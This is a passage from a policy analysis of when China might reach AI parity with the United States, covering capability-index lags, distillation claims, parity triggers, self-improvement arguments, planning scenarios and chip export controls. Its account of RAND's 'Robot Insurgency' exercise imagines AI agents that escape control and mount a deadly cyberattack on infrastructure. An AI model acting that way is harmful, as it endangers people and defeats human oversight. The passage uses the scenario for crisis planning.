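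A rank records how many models are ahead, but not how far ahead they are, so several similar American releases can push a Chinese model down the ranking without much change in the lead. Kimi K3's fall to ninth place by mid-September is therefore weak evidence that the alarm was false, just as its earlier third place was weak evidence that the alarm was justified. The ECI is better evidence, and it suggests that Kimi K3's lag was near the low end of the historical range of four to fourteen months, but not below it.

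Americans also argued about how Moonshot had done it. This affects planning, because Washington could reopen the gap if China had closed it by copying models or renting chips, but could do little if the cause was better research. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable. A Moonshot executive denied it. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Liu that "the timeline is unconvincing", since Moonshot would not have had time to train on its rivals' newest models. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days. Sun's objection is strong against the claim about Fable 5, but weaker against the suspicion that Chinese companies had long been distilling older American models. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of doing that, The Korea Times reported, and Beijing rejected the charge.

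The Decoder reported that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave much of the credit to Moonshot's small, talented team, but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has published a breakdown of how much each contributed.

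DeepSeek R1 had set off a similar alarm in January 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek said it had trained the model for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 came closer to the frontier on the ECI than Kimi K3 did. It scored 139.7, three points below OpenAI's o1, which was then the best American model and five weeks old. But ten weeks later Google released a model almost five points ahead of R1, and in December 2025 the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was about seven months behind the American trend. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

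Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, told Liu that DeepSeek had been a surprise, whereas Kimi K3 was evidence that Chinese progress was "becoming more repeatable". The ECI data offer some support for this view, since Alibaba and DeepSeek each released a model within a month that scored within about two points of Kimi K3.

### How far ahead is far enough

Even with better measurements, Washington would still have to decide what to do with them. In December 2026 Qian offered a psychological explanation for why nobody there could say how large a lead would be enough. In addition to benchmarks, people consider China's other apparent strengths, such as talent, data, electricity and the popularity of its open-weight models, and then no lead feels safe. Many of these strengths are smaller than they first appear. For example, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on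 AI at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian thinks that commentators mistake China's ambitions for achievements and a few striking examples for the general pattern.

The public statements of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fit the diagnosis well. Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." That conclusion would apply equally to a lead of one month or thirty. The Next Web (2026) reported that within weeks he was calling Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" and placing it roughly level with GPT-5.5. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored almost seven points below GPT-5.5, a lag of nearly six months.

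But Qian goes too far in writing that the ECI consistently shows China to be "nowhere close to catching up". A lag of 4.4 months that might really be one month is fairly close. Officials could also say how large a lead they need for a particular task, even though nobody can name one that is large enough for every purpose. Suppose that hospitals and power companies need four months to repair their software after an American model with new hacking skills appears. Given the error in the worked example, Washington would need a measured lead of about seven and a half months to be 95% confident that the true lead is at least four. Kimi K3's lag was well short of that, although the average Chinese lag since 2023 was nearly that long.

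The calculation is crude because it uses a general index to estimate one skill and relies on a lag measured from past data. Still, it would move the debate among officials beyond whether a longer lead is better. They would have to estimate how long the repairs take, and could then decide whether it was cheaper to lengthen the lead or to speed up the repairs.

### Possible triggers and how they fail

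The triggers below are illustrations, and no government has adopted them. For parity in models, the simplest would be a Chinese model scoring within three ECI points of the best American one, which is about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. According to Epoch AI's data, this trigger would have fired twice in 2025, for ten weeks after DeepSeek R1 and for thirteen days after an Alibaba model in July. It would not have fired for Kimi K3, despite the alarm over that model. Both times in 2025, a new American release ended the near-tie, so an irreversible decision made during either one would have been a mistake.

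Officials could require the gap to stay below three points for six months. That would filter out brief ties and some of the error in the scores, which is about as large as the threshold. But if the Chinese model was open-weight, anyone could download it while the government waited. How long to wait should depend on the response being considered. A single reading could be enough to send warnings to hospitals and release money for repairs, since those steps are useful even after a false alarm. Officials should have the longer record before they rewrite export controls or military plans.

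Developers can also train for the test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, which raises their scores faster than their models' general ability. Widely watched rankings are especially vulnerable to this. The State of AI Report has been watching for a Chinese model to take first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but its editors would then check whether the lead held up in coding, reasoning and work with images. The US government could make a similar check with CAISI's private tests, and set the trigger at a Chinese model that matches an American one less than three months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have met that standard on DeepSeek's own figures but not on CAISI's. However, government testers can't always run all their private tests. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their cyber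 evaluations on it before the open-weight release.

Unreleased models can make the American lead look smaller or larger than it is. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold back their best models for safety reasons, a trigger based on public models may fire while the real lead is still long. If a Chinese company gives its best model only to the state, the trigger may never fire, even if China has caught up. Washington could ask American developers for confidential scores, but it would need intelligence to assess unreleased Chinese models. Comparing secret American models with public Chinese ones would overstate the lead.

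A trigger for declaring parity in compute might be Chinese developers having half as much AI compute as American ones, including chips they rent abroad. An estimate based on where chips are installed would understate China's compute, because it would miss the rented chips and probably many smuggled ones. Counting Chinese chips one for one with much faster American chips would overstate it.

Officials might conclude that China has reached military parity when Chinese units routinely use AI to plan operations in large exercises and US forces no longer gain anything from their own AI in American war games. Both signs are open to doubt, because an army can stage an exercise for foreign observers or hide what it can do, and the designers of a war game choose many of the assumptions that decide the result. The evidence may also arrive years after the change, so this trigger suits slow decisions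 about weapons and training better than emergencies.

A trigger for parity in economic use could be that Chinese manufacturers use AI in daily production as widely as American ones for two years running, with similar gains in output per worker. Surveys might count a chatbot trial as adoption, and a boom or recession could hide the gains. Tests of the models themselves would not replace these measures. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them got everything working. The models were already at parity on a task that easy and differed only in price, with Alibaba's model costing $4.08 and Fable 5 costing $48.99.

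## Choosing what to assume about the effects of parity

Officials who agreed that China had reached parity in models could still disagree about what to do next. Those who expected AI to start improving itself would treat parity as an emergency, because a lead of a few weeks might then decide which country dominated the other. Those who expected steady progress that rivals soon copy would worry more about stronger competitors and better-equipped hackers. A plan must either assume that one group is right or work in both cases.

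### Whether a small lead grows

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, it needs no human help. Some people expect it to decide the contest between the US and China. They point out that AI can do some AI research, and argue that research will speed up as AI takes over more of the work, because a company can run thousands of copies of an automated researcher day and night. The better models that result will speed up research again. On this view, the first country to enter this loop will gain a decisive advantage, even over a rival that was only weeks behind.

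Much of the support for this view comes from the companies building the models. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many of their leaders expect AI to keep improving predictably as they add data and compute. That could bring superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, within three to five years.

Self-improvement would matter so much because it could widen the gap in capability even if China stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI ability doubles every twelve months in both countries and that China is six months behind. American models are then always about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. Now suppose that self-improvement halves the time each successive doubling takes, from twelve months to six, then three, and so on. With China still six months behind, American models are twice as capable after 18 months and almost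 five times as capable after 22.5 months.

On the same arithmetic, ability would become infinite in month 24, so something must slow the process down. The limit might be a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that take a fixed time however clever the researcher is. The weakest premise is that research would accelerate for long enough to open a decisive gap before it met one of these limits, and nobody knows where those limits are. If both countries' models were level when the loop began, the country with more chips, currently the United States, might pull ahead because it could run more automated researchers.

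The opposing view is that AI has no point of take-off. Competitors learn from each advance by using the product, reading the published research or hiring the people who did it, and within months they have something similar. Prices fall, and the advantage passes to whoever makes the best use of models that everyone can get. This view's weakest premise is that copying will stay this easy, because a company that used its best model only for its own research would give rivals far less to copy.

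A lead could also grow without self-improvement. RAND's study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) used simulations to find out when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns into lasting economic dominance. A lead can grow through data, because a company with more users learns more from them, or through money, when a leader spends its profits on infrastructure that a follower can't afford. In the simulations, the spread of technology erodes the lead below certain thresholds and the two economies converge, but above them even a modest lead compounds. RAND also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to catch up later. Simulations can't establish which side of the thresholds the real economy is on, but these results mean that officials should watch investment and market share as well as signs of self-improvement.

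### Graylin's case that there is no finish line

Alvin Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and is now an honorary fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that Washington is wrong to treat AI as a race with a finish line. He says AI improves continuously and in many directions, so no single threshold makes whoever crosses it all-powerful, and rivals will reproduce whatever the leader builds. Even the American nuclear monopoly, he notes, lasted only four years. By his account, China's lag in AI shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. He adds that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025.

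Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A lead of two or three months is far smaller than the one CAISI estimated in spring 2026, and a four-year lead in AI would be enormous.

Graylin's best argument is that a country that leads in AI might not have time to use its advantage. If the United States built superintelligence first, he thinks its advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it was willing to use the system, untested, in an all-out strike on China. Even a successful strike would bring devastating retaliation. Graylin also says that security accreditation can take the US military more than a year, and cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. The United States might have gentler ways to use its advantage, such as better spying or economic pressure, but these would also take time.

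The obvious reply to Graylin is that full self-improvement would create something very like a finish line. Once AI could improve itself without human help, the leader might move too fast for anyone to follow, even if AI went on improving for decades. His examples of successful copying all come from a period when people still directed the research and companies sold access to most of their best models. He argues that secrets leak, and mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Claude Mythos. He also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, matched Mythos at hacking. But OpenAI is American, so that example shows how briefly one company can stay ahead without showing how long a country can.

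The two camps also disagree about what kind of game the countries are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and collects the larger reward. If both governments believe that the reward for being first outweighs the risks of hurrying, both hurry, even when they would be better off if both slowed down. Because the result depends on what governments believe about the reward, a mistaken belief that being first brings a decisive advantage could start a real race.

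Graylin prefers the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares by putting AI to work in factories and hospitals. The analogy fails if one country can build superintelligence alone, and whether one can is disputed. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that exactly one country gets AGI, which leaves out the case in which both do.

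### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, whose 2022 speech committed the United States to the largest possible lead, has since proposed a way to plan without settling this argument. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, published it in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, and it also appeared as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or focusing on using what others invent. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

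| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | Is China racing? | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls to the limit, discuss restraint with Beijing |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down enough for safety work, share access with allies |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Strengthen defences at home, keep up at the frontier, help keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states |
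| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences or to block others, invest in robotics |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily, speed up adoption, keep export controls |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity, keep the critical technology at home |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Make the spread of American AI abroad a core aim of foreign policy |
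| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Parity fits best in Worlds Three and Seven, where copying is easy and China is racing, though it does not define any of these worlds. In World Three, which has superintelligence, Sullivan and Feldman would give up on containing the technology and put resilience first, preparing computer networks, infrastructure, biosecurity and the armed forces for attack. They would still race, but defensively, matching each advance in AI with new protection. An agreement with Beijing would be hard to enforce, though they think the shared danger might make one easier to reach.

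In World Seven, which has no superintelligence, they expect the United States and China to compete mainly over whose systems other countries use. They would give the Development Finance Corporation, a US government lender, more money to help American and allied companies build data centres abroad. They would also consider publishing or widely licensing safe versions of important American models. They would still work on frontier AI, because falling behind a China that is racing to develop it could endanger American networks and military secrets.

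In a third case of parity, China reaches superintelligence by its own efforts in World One, where copying is hard. If both countries get there, Sullivan and Feldman recommend guardrails, communication, restraint and joint efforts to keep control of the systems. If China gets there first, they say only that Washington should be ready to "manage and mitigate the harms".

Chip controls lose much of their value in both World Three and World Seven. Sullivan and Feldman write that the controls would be "essentially useless" in World Three if China had built a good alternative to American chips, which is a considerable concession from Sullivan. If China was catching up through distillation or theft instead, the controls could still give the US more time.

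Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to have a "ready-to-execute plan" for each of the eight worlds. Officials would choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test every policy against it. They would hedge with policies that also work in the most dangerous worlds or that a later government could reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the base case was wrong, and the National Security Council would test policies against the other worlds. This amounts to a request for a parity plan from a prominent supporter of export controls. Sullivan and Feldman name things to watch, such as how quickly rivals reproduce new abilities, but they don't specify what results should make officials change course.

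Copying may also be both easy and hard, since Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that software may be easier to copy than the hardware and skills behind it. A government that had to answer "easy" or "hard" could therefore wrongly take a Chinese model as proof that China had everything it needed, or wrongly assume that the chip shortage offered protection against the model.

The choice of a base case matters a great deal, as a commentary from Brookings, another Washington think tank, shows. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) judged Trump's decision to sell China more advanced chips by whether superintelligence was near. It argued that AI progress had apparently "hit a wall", so the strict controls had lost their main justification. In fact, scores were rising unusually fast that winter, and two months later Anthropic introduced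 Mythos.

Brookings' point that Chinese companies had built capable models despite the controls was better supported. But superintelligence is only one of the three questions, and Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls even if AI levelled off, as long as copying was hard and China was racing.

### Planning for bad cases without agreement

Other planners would spend less effort choosing a base case. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) describe how events overturned the plans of three presidents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's attempt to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia invaded Ukraine while Joe Biden was seeking "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. In each case, officials could see the underlying trends but had not planned for the worst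 outcome. Chorev and Predd think AI could overturn a president's plans in the same way this decade. They want leaders to prepare for that possibility, whether they are optimistic or sceptical about the technology, and to identify practical steps they can take now.

Jim Mitre, a colleague of Predd's at RAND, applied similar advice to China. In his congressional testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he listed a technological surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead" among the events the government should have plans ready for.

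This is good advice because the argument about self-improvement may not end until it is too late to prepare. But "the worst" could mean a Chinese breakthrough, which seems to call for more speed, or an AI that nobody can control, which seems to call for less. Assuming the worst about China could also make matters worse, since in Abraham and colleagues' model, believing that the prize is huge is enough to make both countries hurry. Officials can limit that danger by separating plans they would carry out only in a crisis from steps they take now, and by choosing immediate steps that threaten nobody, such as repairing software.

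Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a whole strategy on steps of that kind. They borrow from the Cold War, when each superpower became harder to disarm in a surprise attack and so had less reason to fear one. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down, so it suits parity unusually well. However, defences that are adequate against an equal might fail against a rival rapidly improving itself.

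### What players did in crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of how officials might behave. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and debate what to recommend. In a second turn they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. By the autumn of 2025, Girven, who works on the series, had counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

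Two of the scenarios RAND has reported on, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, provide only indirect evidence about parity, because players never faced a China that had already matched the United States in AI. Two Moonshots comes closer. Players learn that Beijing will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions, in which players often wanted more investment, looser energy rules and access for AI companies to government data, some of it classified.

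The players in Two Moonshots also split over decisive advantage. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage favoured aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. At parity, officials would need that judgement even more and have less time to make it.

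In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the culprit was known, players wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked but needed its help if an AI had escaped, and these responses were incompatible. They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense in either case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They also wished Washington had set up a private channel to Beijing beforehand. Parity would make their problem harder, because the suspects would include anyone with a Chinese open-weight model.

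The players in Robot Insurgency were a small sample, mostly of analysts. Of the 50 people in its four sessions, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also chose the crisis and the information that players received. Smith and colleagues treat the sessions as a way to find questions and missing capabilities, and say that judging which policies work best will take many more runs. Players' support for a policy is therefore a reason to examine it, but poor evidence that it would succeed.

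Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a game with teams for governments and technology companies, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. If that is realistic, a visible American lead risks provoking an attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

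### Options that work in more than one world

The table below is the author's illustration, and no government has adopted its ratings. All three worlds in the table begin with parity in models. In the first, AI self-improvement turns small leads into large ones. In the second, AI becomes extremely powerful, but rivals copy each advance. In the third, progress is gradual, and rivals also copy each advance.

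| Policy option | Small leads grow quickly | Powerful AI, quickly copied | Gradual progress, quickly copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme to reach superintelligence first | Could be decisive, but raises the risk of accidents and war | Little lasting gain | Mostly wasted |
| Tighter chip controls | Help, by limiting how many automated researchers China can run | Buy time, unless China has good chips of its own | Help little and cost sales |
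| Repairs and back-ups for critical systems | Help, but may not stop a far stronger attacker | Help a great deal | Help against criminals and spies |
| Crisis channel with Beijing | Helps prevent a panicked attack | Helps keep AI from terrorists | Helps a little, mainly after cyberattacks |
| Finance for American AI abroad | Helps little | Helps somewhat | Helps a great deal |

Repairs and the crisis channel help in all three worlds, although neither would be enough in the first. Finance for American AI abroad helps most where progress is gradual, and chip controls help most where small leads grow. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason to favour resilience. He measures success in AI by the gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles failures well can be more successful than its rival even if its models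 are no better.

Of the options, the crash programme depends most on the argument about self-improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would gain the United States 100 points in the first world and lose it 20 in either of the others. If p is the chance of the first world, the programme breaks even when 100p = 20(1 − p), or p = 1/6 (about 17%). Officials who thought the chance was 30% would start the programme, and those who thought it was 5% would not. Both groups could agree to repair the software in hospitals and power stations, since that helps whatever p is.

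## How long export controls could delay parity

Export controls are Washington's main way of giving hospitals and power companies the time they need to repair their software. So far the controls have held back China's supply of compute much more than they have held back its models.

### Four years of rules

The Commerce Department issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces. But Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made slightly altered versions that it could still sell to China. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that these chips made DeepSeek's rise possible. In October 2023 Commerce replaced its limit on how fast chips exchange data with one on performance density, meaning processing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to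 catch chips passing through them on their way to China, according to *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a Mondaq legal note.

The Trump administration's reversals of 2025 began with the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules. In December, Trump also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The Commerce Department put that decision into effect on 13 January 2026. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began judging each application separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A large stock of the chips is reportedly in Hong Kong.

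The next big change, on 16 November 2026, dealt with remote access, which means renting chips in another country over the internet instead of importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard unit for comparing compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Training a frontier model takes at least thousands of chips. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some operators already providing this service have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

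The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. It also requires Chinese firms to get a licence before TSMC, Samsung and other foreign manufacturers can make advanced chips for them.

The rule has two large gaps. It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, and Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that he therefore expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to northern Virginia. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, which pick the next video or product to show someone. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the main customer of the company behind Malaysia's two largest sites, and ByteDance could try to claim that exemption.

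Commerce may also have to defend the rule in court. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its powers because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had therefore supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it that power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A data-centre company that challenged the rule could cite Commerce's support for the bill as evidence that the department needed a new law.

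### Smuggling, renting and copying

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, according to the Hindustan Times. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. McGuire told ChinaTalk that, relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had become the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips. He thinks the new licences will help but will push smugglers into other countries, and he wants Washington to be told about every very large order anywhere in the world.

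The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company was diverting Nvidia chips to China. In June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises and Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Commerce did not put it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, when it also added six companies linked to it. These were the first additions to the list in more than a year, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says that it obeys US export controls, and Commerce and the Justice Department have defended their investigation. The 17 months between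 the inspection and the blacklisting were more than twice the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

Rented chips matter out of proportion to their number because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In April it estimated the overall share at more than a third, so none of these figures is firm. According to Institute for Progress figures reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews, Chinese companies' rented compute would have nearly tripled by the end of 2027 without new restrictions.

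The delay from the remote-access rule depends mostly on how much of this renting the rule stops. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title therefore seems to be based on the rule stopping about half of the rented compute. The delay in models would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

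Chip rules do not prevent distillation, because a developer anywhere can query an American model over the internet. Legislating against distillation is awkward because it is also a normal service; OpenAI, for instance, sells tools that let customers distil its models (CNAS, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on unauthorised distillation. Distillation is only one way to copy, and ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to meet less wind. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American ones have already proved, buy the same training material later at a lower price, read published research or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

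Kyle Chan told Lin that measures against distillation soon affect the fine-tuning of intermediate versions of a model, while limits on renting compute affect the huge training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Small developers like Z.ai and Moonshot are more exposed than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have stockpiled Nvidia chips and have other income.

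### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, presents two scenarios for US policy. Both compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

In the transactional scenario, Trump bargains with access to chips, and Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud companies. The American advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it has fallen to 5 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and to 3 times if it grows fast. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The advantage doubles in 2027, from 6 times to 12, and in 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only 5 times if it grows fast. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, because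 fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

Inverting the ratios shows how much compute China has in 2030 for every 100 units in the United States. With slow chip production, China has 6 units under strict enforcement and 20 under the transactional policy. With fast production, it has 20 and 33. If the American total is about the same in every case, access to American chips adds 13 or 14 units to China's total, and so does fast Chinese chip production. Chinese factories could therefore affect the result about as much as American policy does by 2030.

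None of these cases comes close to equal compute. Other published ratios differ mainly because they measure different things. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to one is for AI training compute, whereas Rhodium counts all installed compute. Epoch AI's ratio of seven to one leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. David Feith, comparing individual chips in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, a figure unrelated to Rhodium's 17. Comparisons of annual production give the largest ratios. One analysis forecasts that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of 25 to one, but annual production excludes older chips that are still in use.

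All the estimates for China are also rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents using two independent methods, but it claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

### How models could draw level with less compute

China could reach parity in models long before parity in compute because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. A rival with a fifth of the compute is therefore some number of months behind, and not five times worse. ChinaTalk's estimates allow a rough conversion. Suppose that Rhodium's starting ratio of 6 corresponds to the 13 months by which China would trail if it could copy nothing, and that every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Then for any ratio G,

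lag without copying = 13 × log G / log 6

Copying currently saves China about six and a half of those 13 months. In future it might save half of whatever the lag would otherwise be, or still save six and a half months. The table shows both cases. The months are illustrative and are not Rhodium's estimates.

| Case | American advantage in compute | Lag with no copying | Lag if copying saves half | Lag if copying saves 6.5 months |
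|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 2030, transactional, slow Chinese chip growth | 5 times | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 2030, transactional, fast Chinese chip growth | 3 times | 8 months | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 2030, strict, slow Chinese chip growth | 17 times | 21 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 2030, strict, fast Chinese chip growth | 5 times | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |

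A lag of a month and a half is less than two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, too small to distinguish from error in the scores. At that lag, China would have reached parity in models for most purposes with a third of America's compute. The calculation rests on a single observation, and a difference of a few months in either direction would change the answer. Better copying, the theft of a finished model or a Chinese discovery about training would shorten every lag in the table.

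China could also concentrate its chips. If the United States had 100 units of compute split evenly among five companies, and China had 20 units in one company, that company could train as large a model as any American one. In practice, several Chinese companies compete for the chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that they would have to pool their chips more than any American developer does. Beijing could order them to, but it would be relying on one developer to succeed.

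Heim argued in 2025 that export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop one training run, because a country short of chips can still make a flagship model but cannot run as many experiments or serve as many users. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and two of them came very close for a few weeks. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium researchers Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), rated the two sides "at parity" in AI models but judged the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. The parity rating is generous to China, given the lags measured that summer, but a parity plan should expect this combination of similar models and unequal computing resources.

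### Claims that controls could lengthen the lead

Two forecasts from the spring of 2026 predicted that tighter controls could do much more than slow the loss of the US lead. In April McGuire wrote in the Financial Times article *China's own Mythos is coming* that the lead could grow from seven months to 18 or more. He argued that each extra month would give another bank, hospital or power grid time to secure itself. In May Anthropic's *2028* suggested that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

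Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States has closed loopholes in its chip export controls and acted against distillation, and China does not get the abilities that American models gain in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap AI systems abroad, and has broken into critical infrastructure in most countries. It reaches this position "despite a weak semiconductor production capacity", so Anthropic also thinks that near-parity in models is possible without parity in compute. Anthropic's proposals are aimed at preventing the worse scenario, and none address what the United States should do if it happens.

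Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. They would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips and prevent them from copying Claude, and with fewer Chinese buyers, more chips would be available to companies like Anthropic. Its argument could still be right, and McGuire, who doesn't sell AI, reaches a similar number. But he helped run technology policy when the controls were new, and neither he nor Anthropic has published a calculation to support the forecast.

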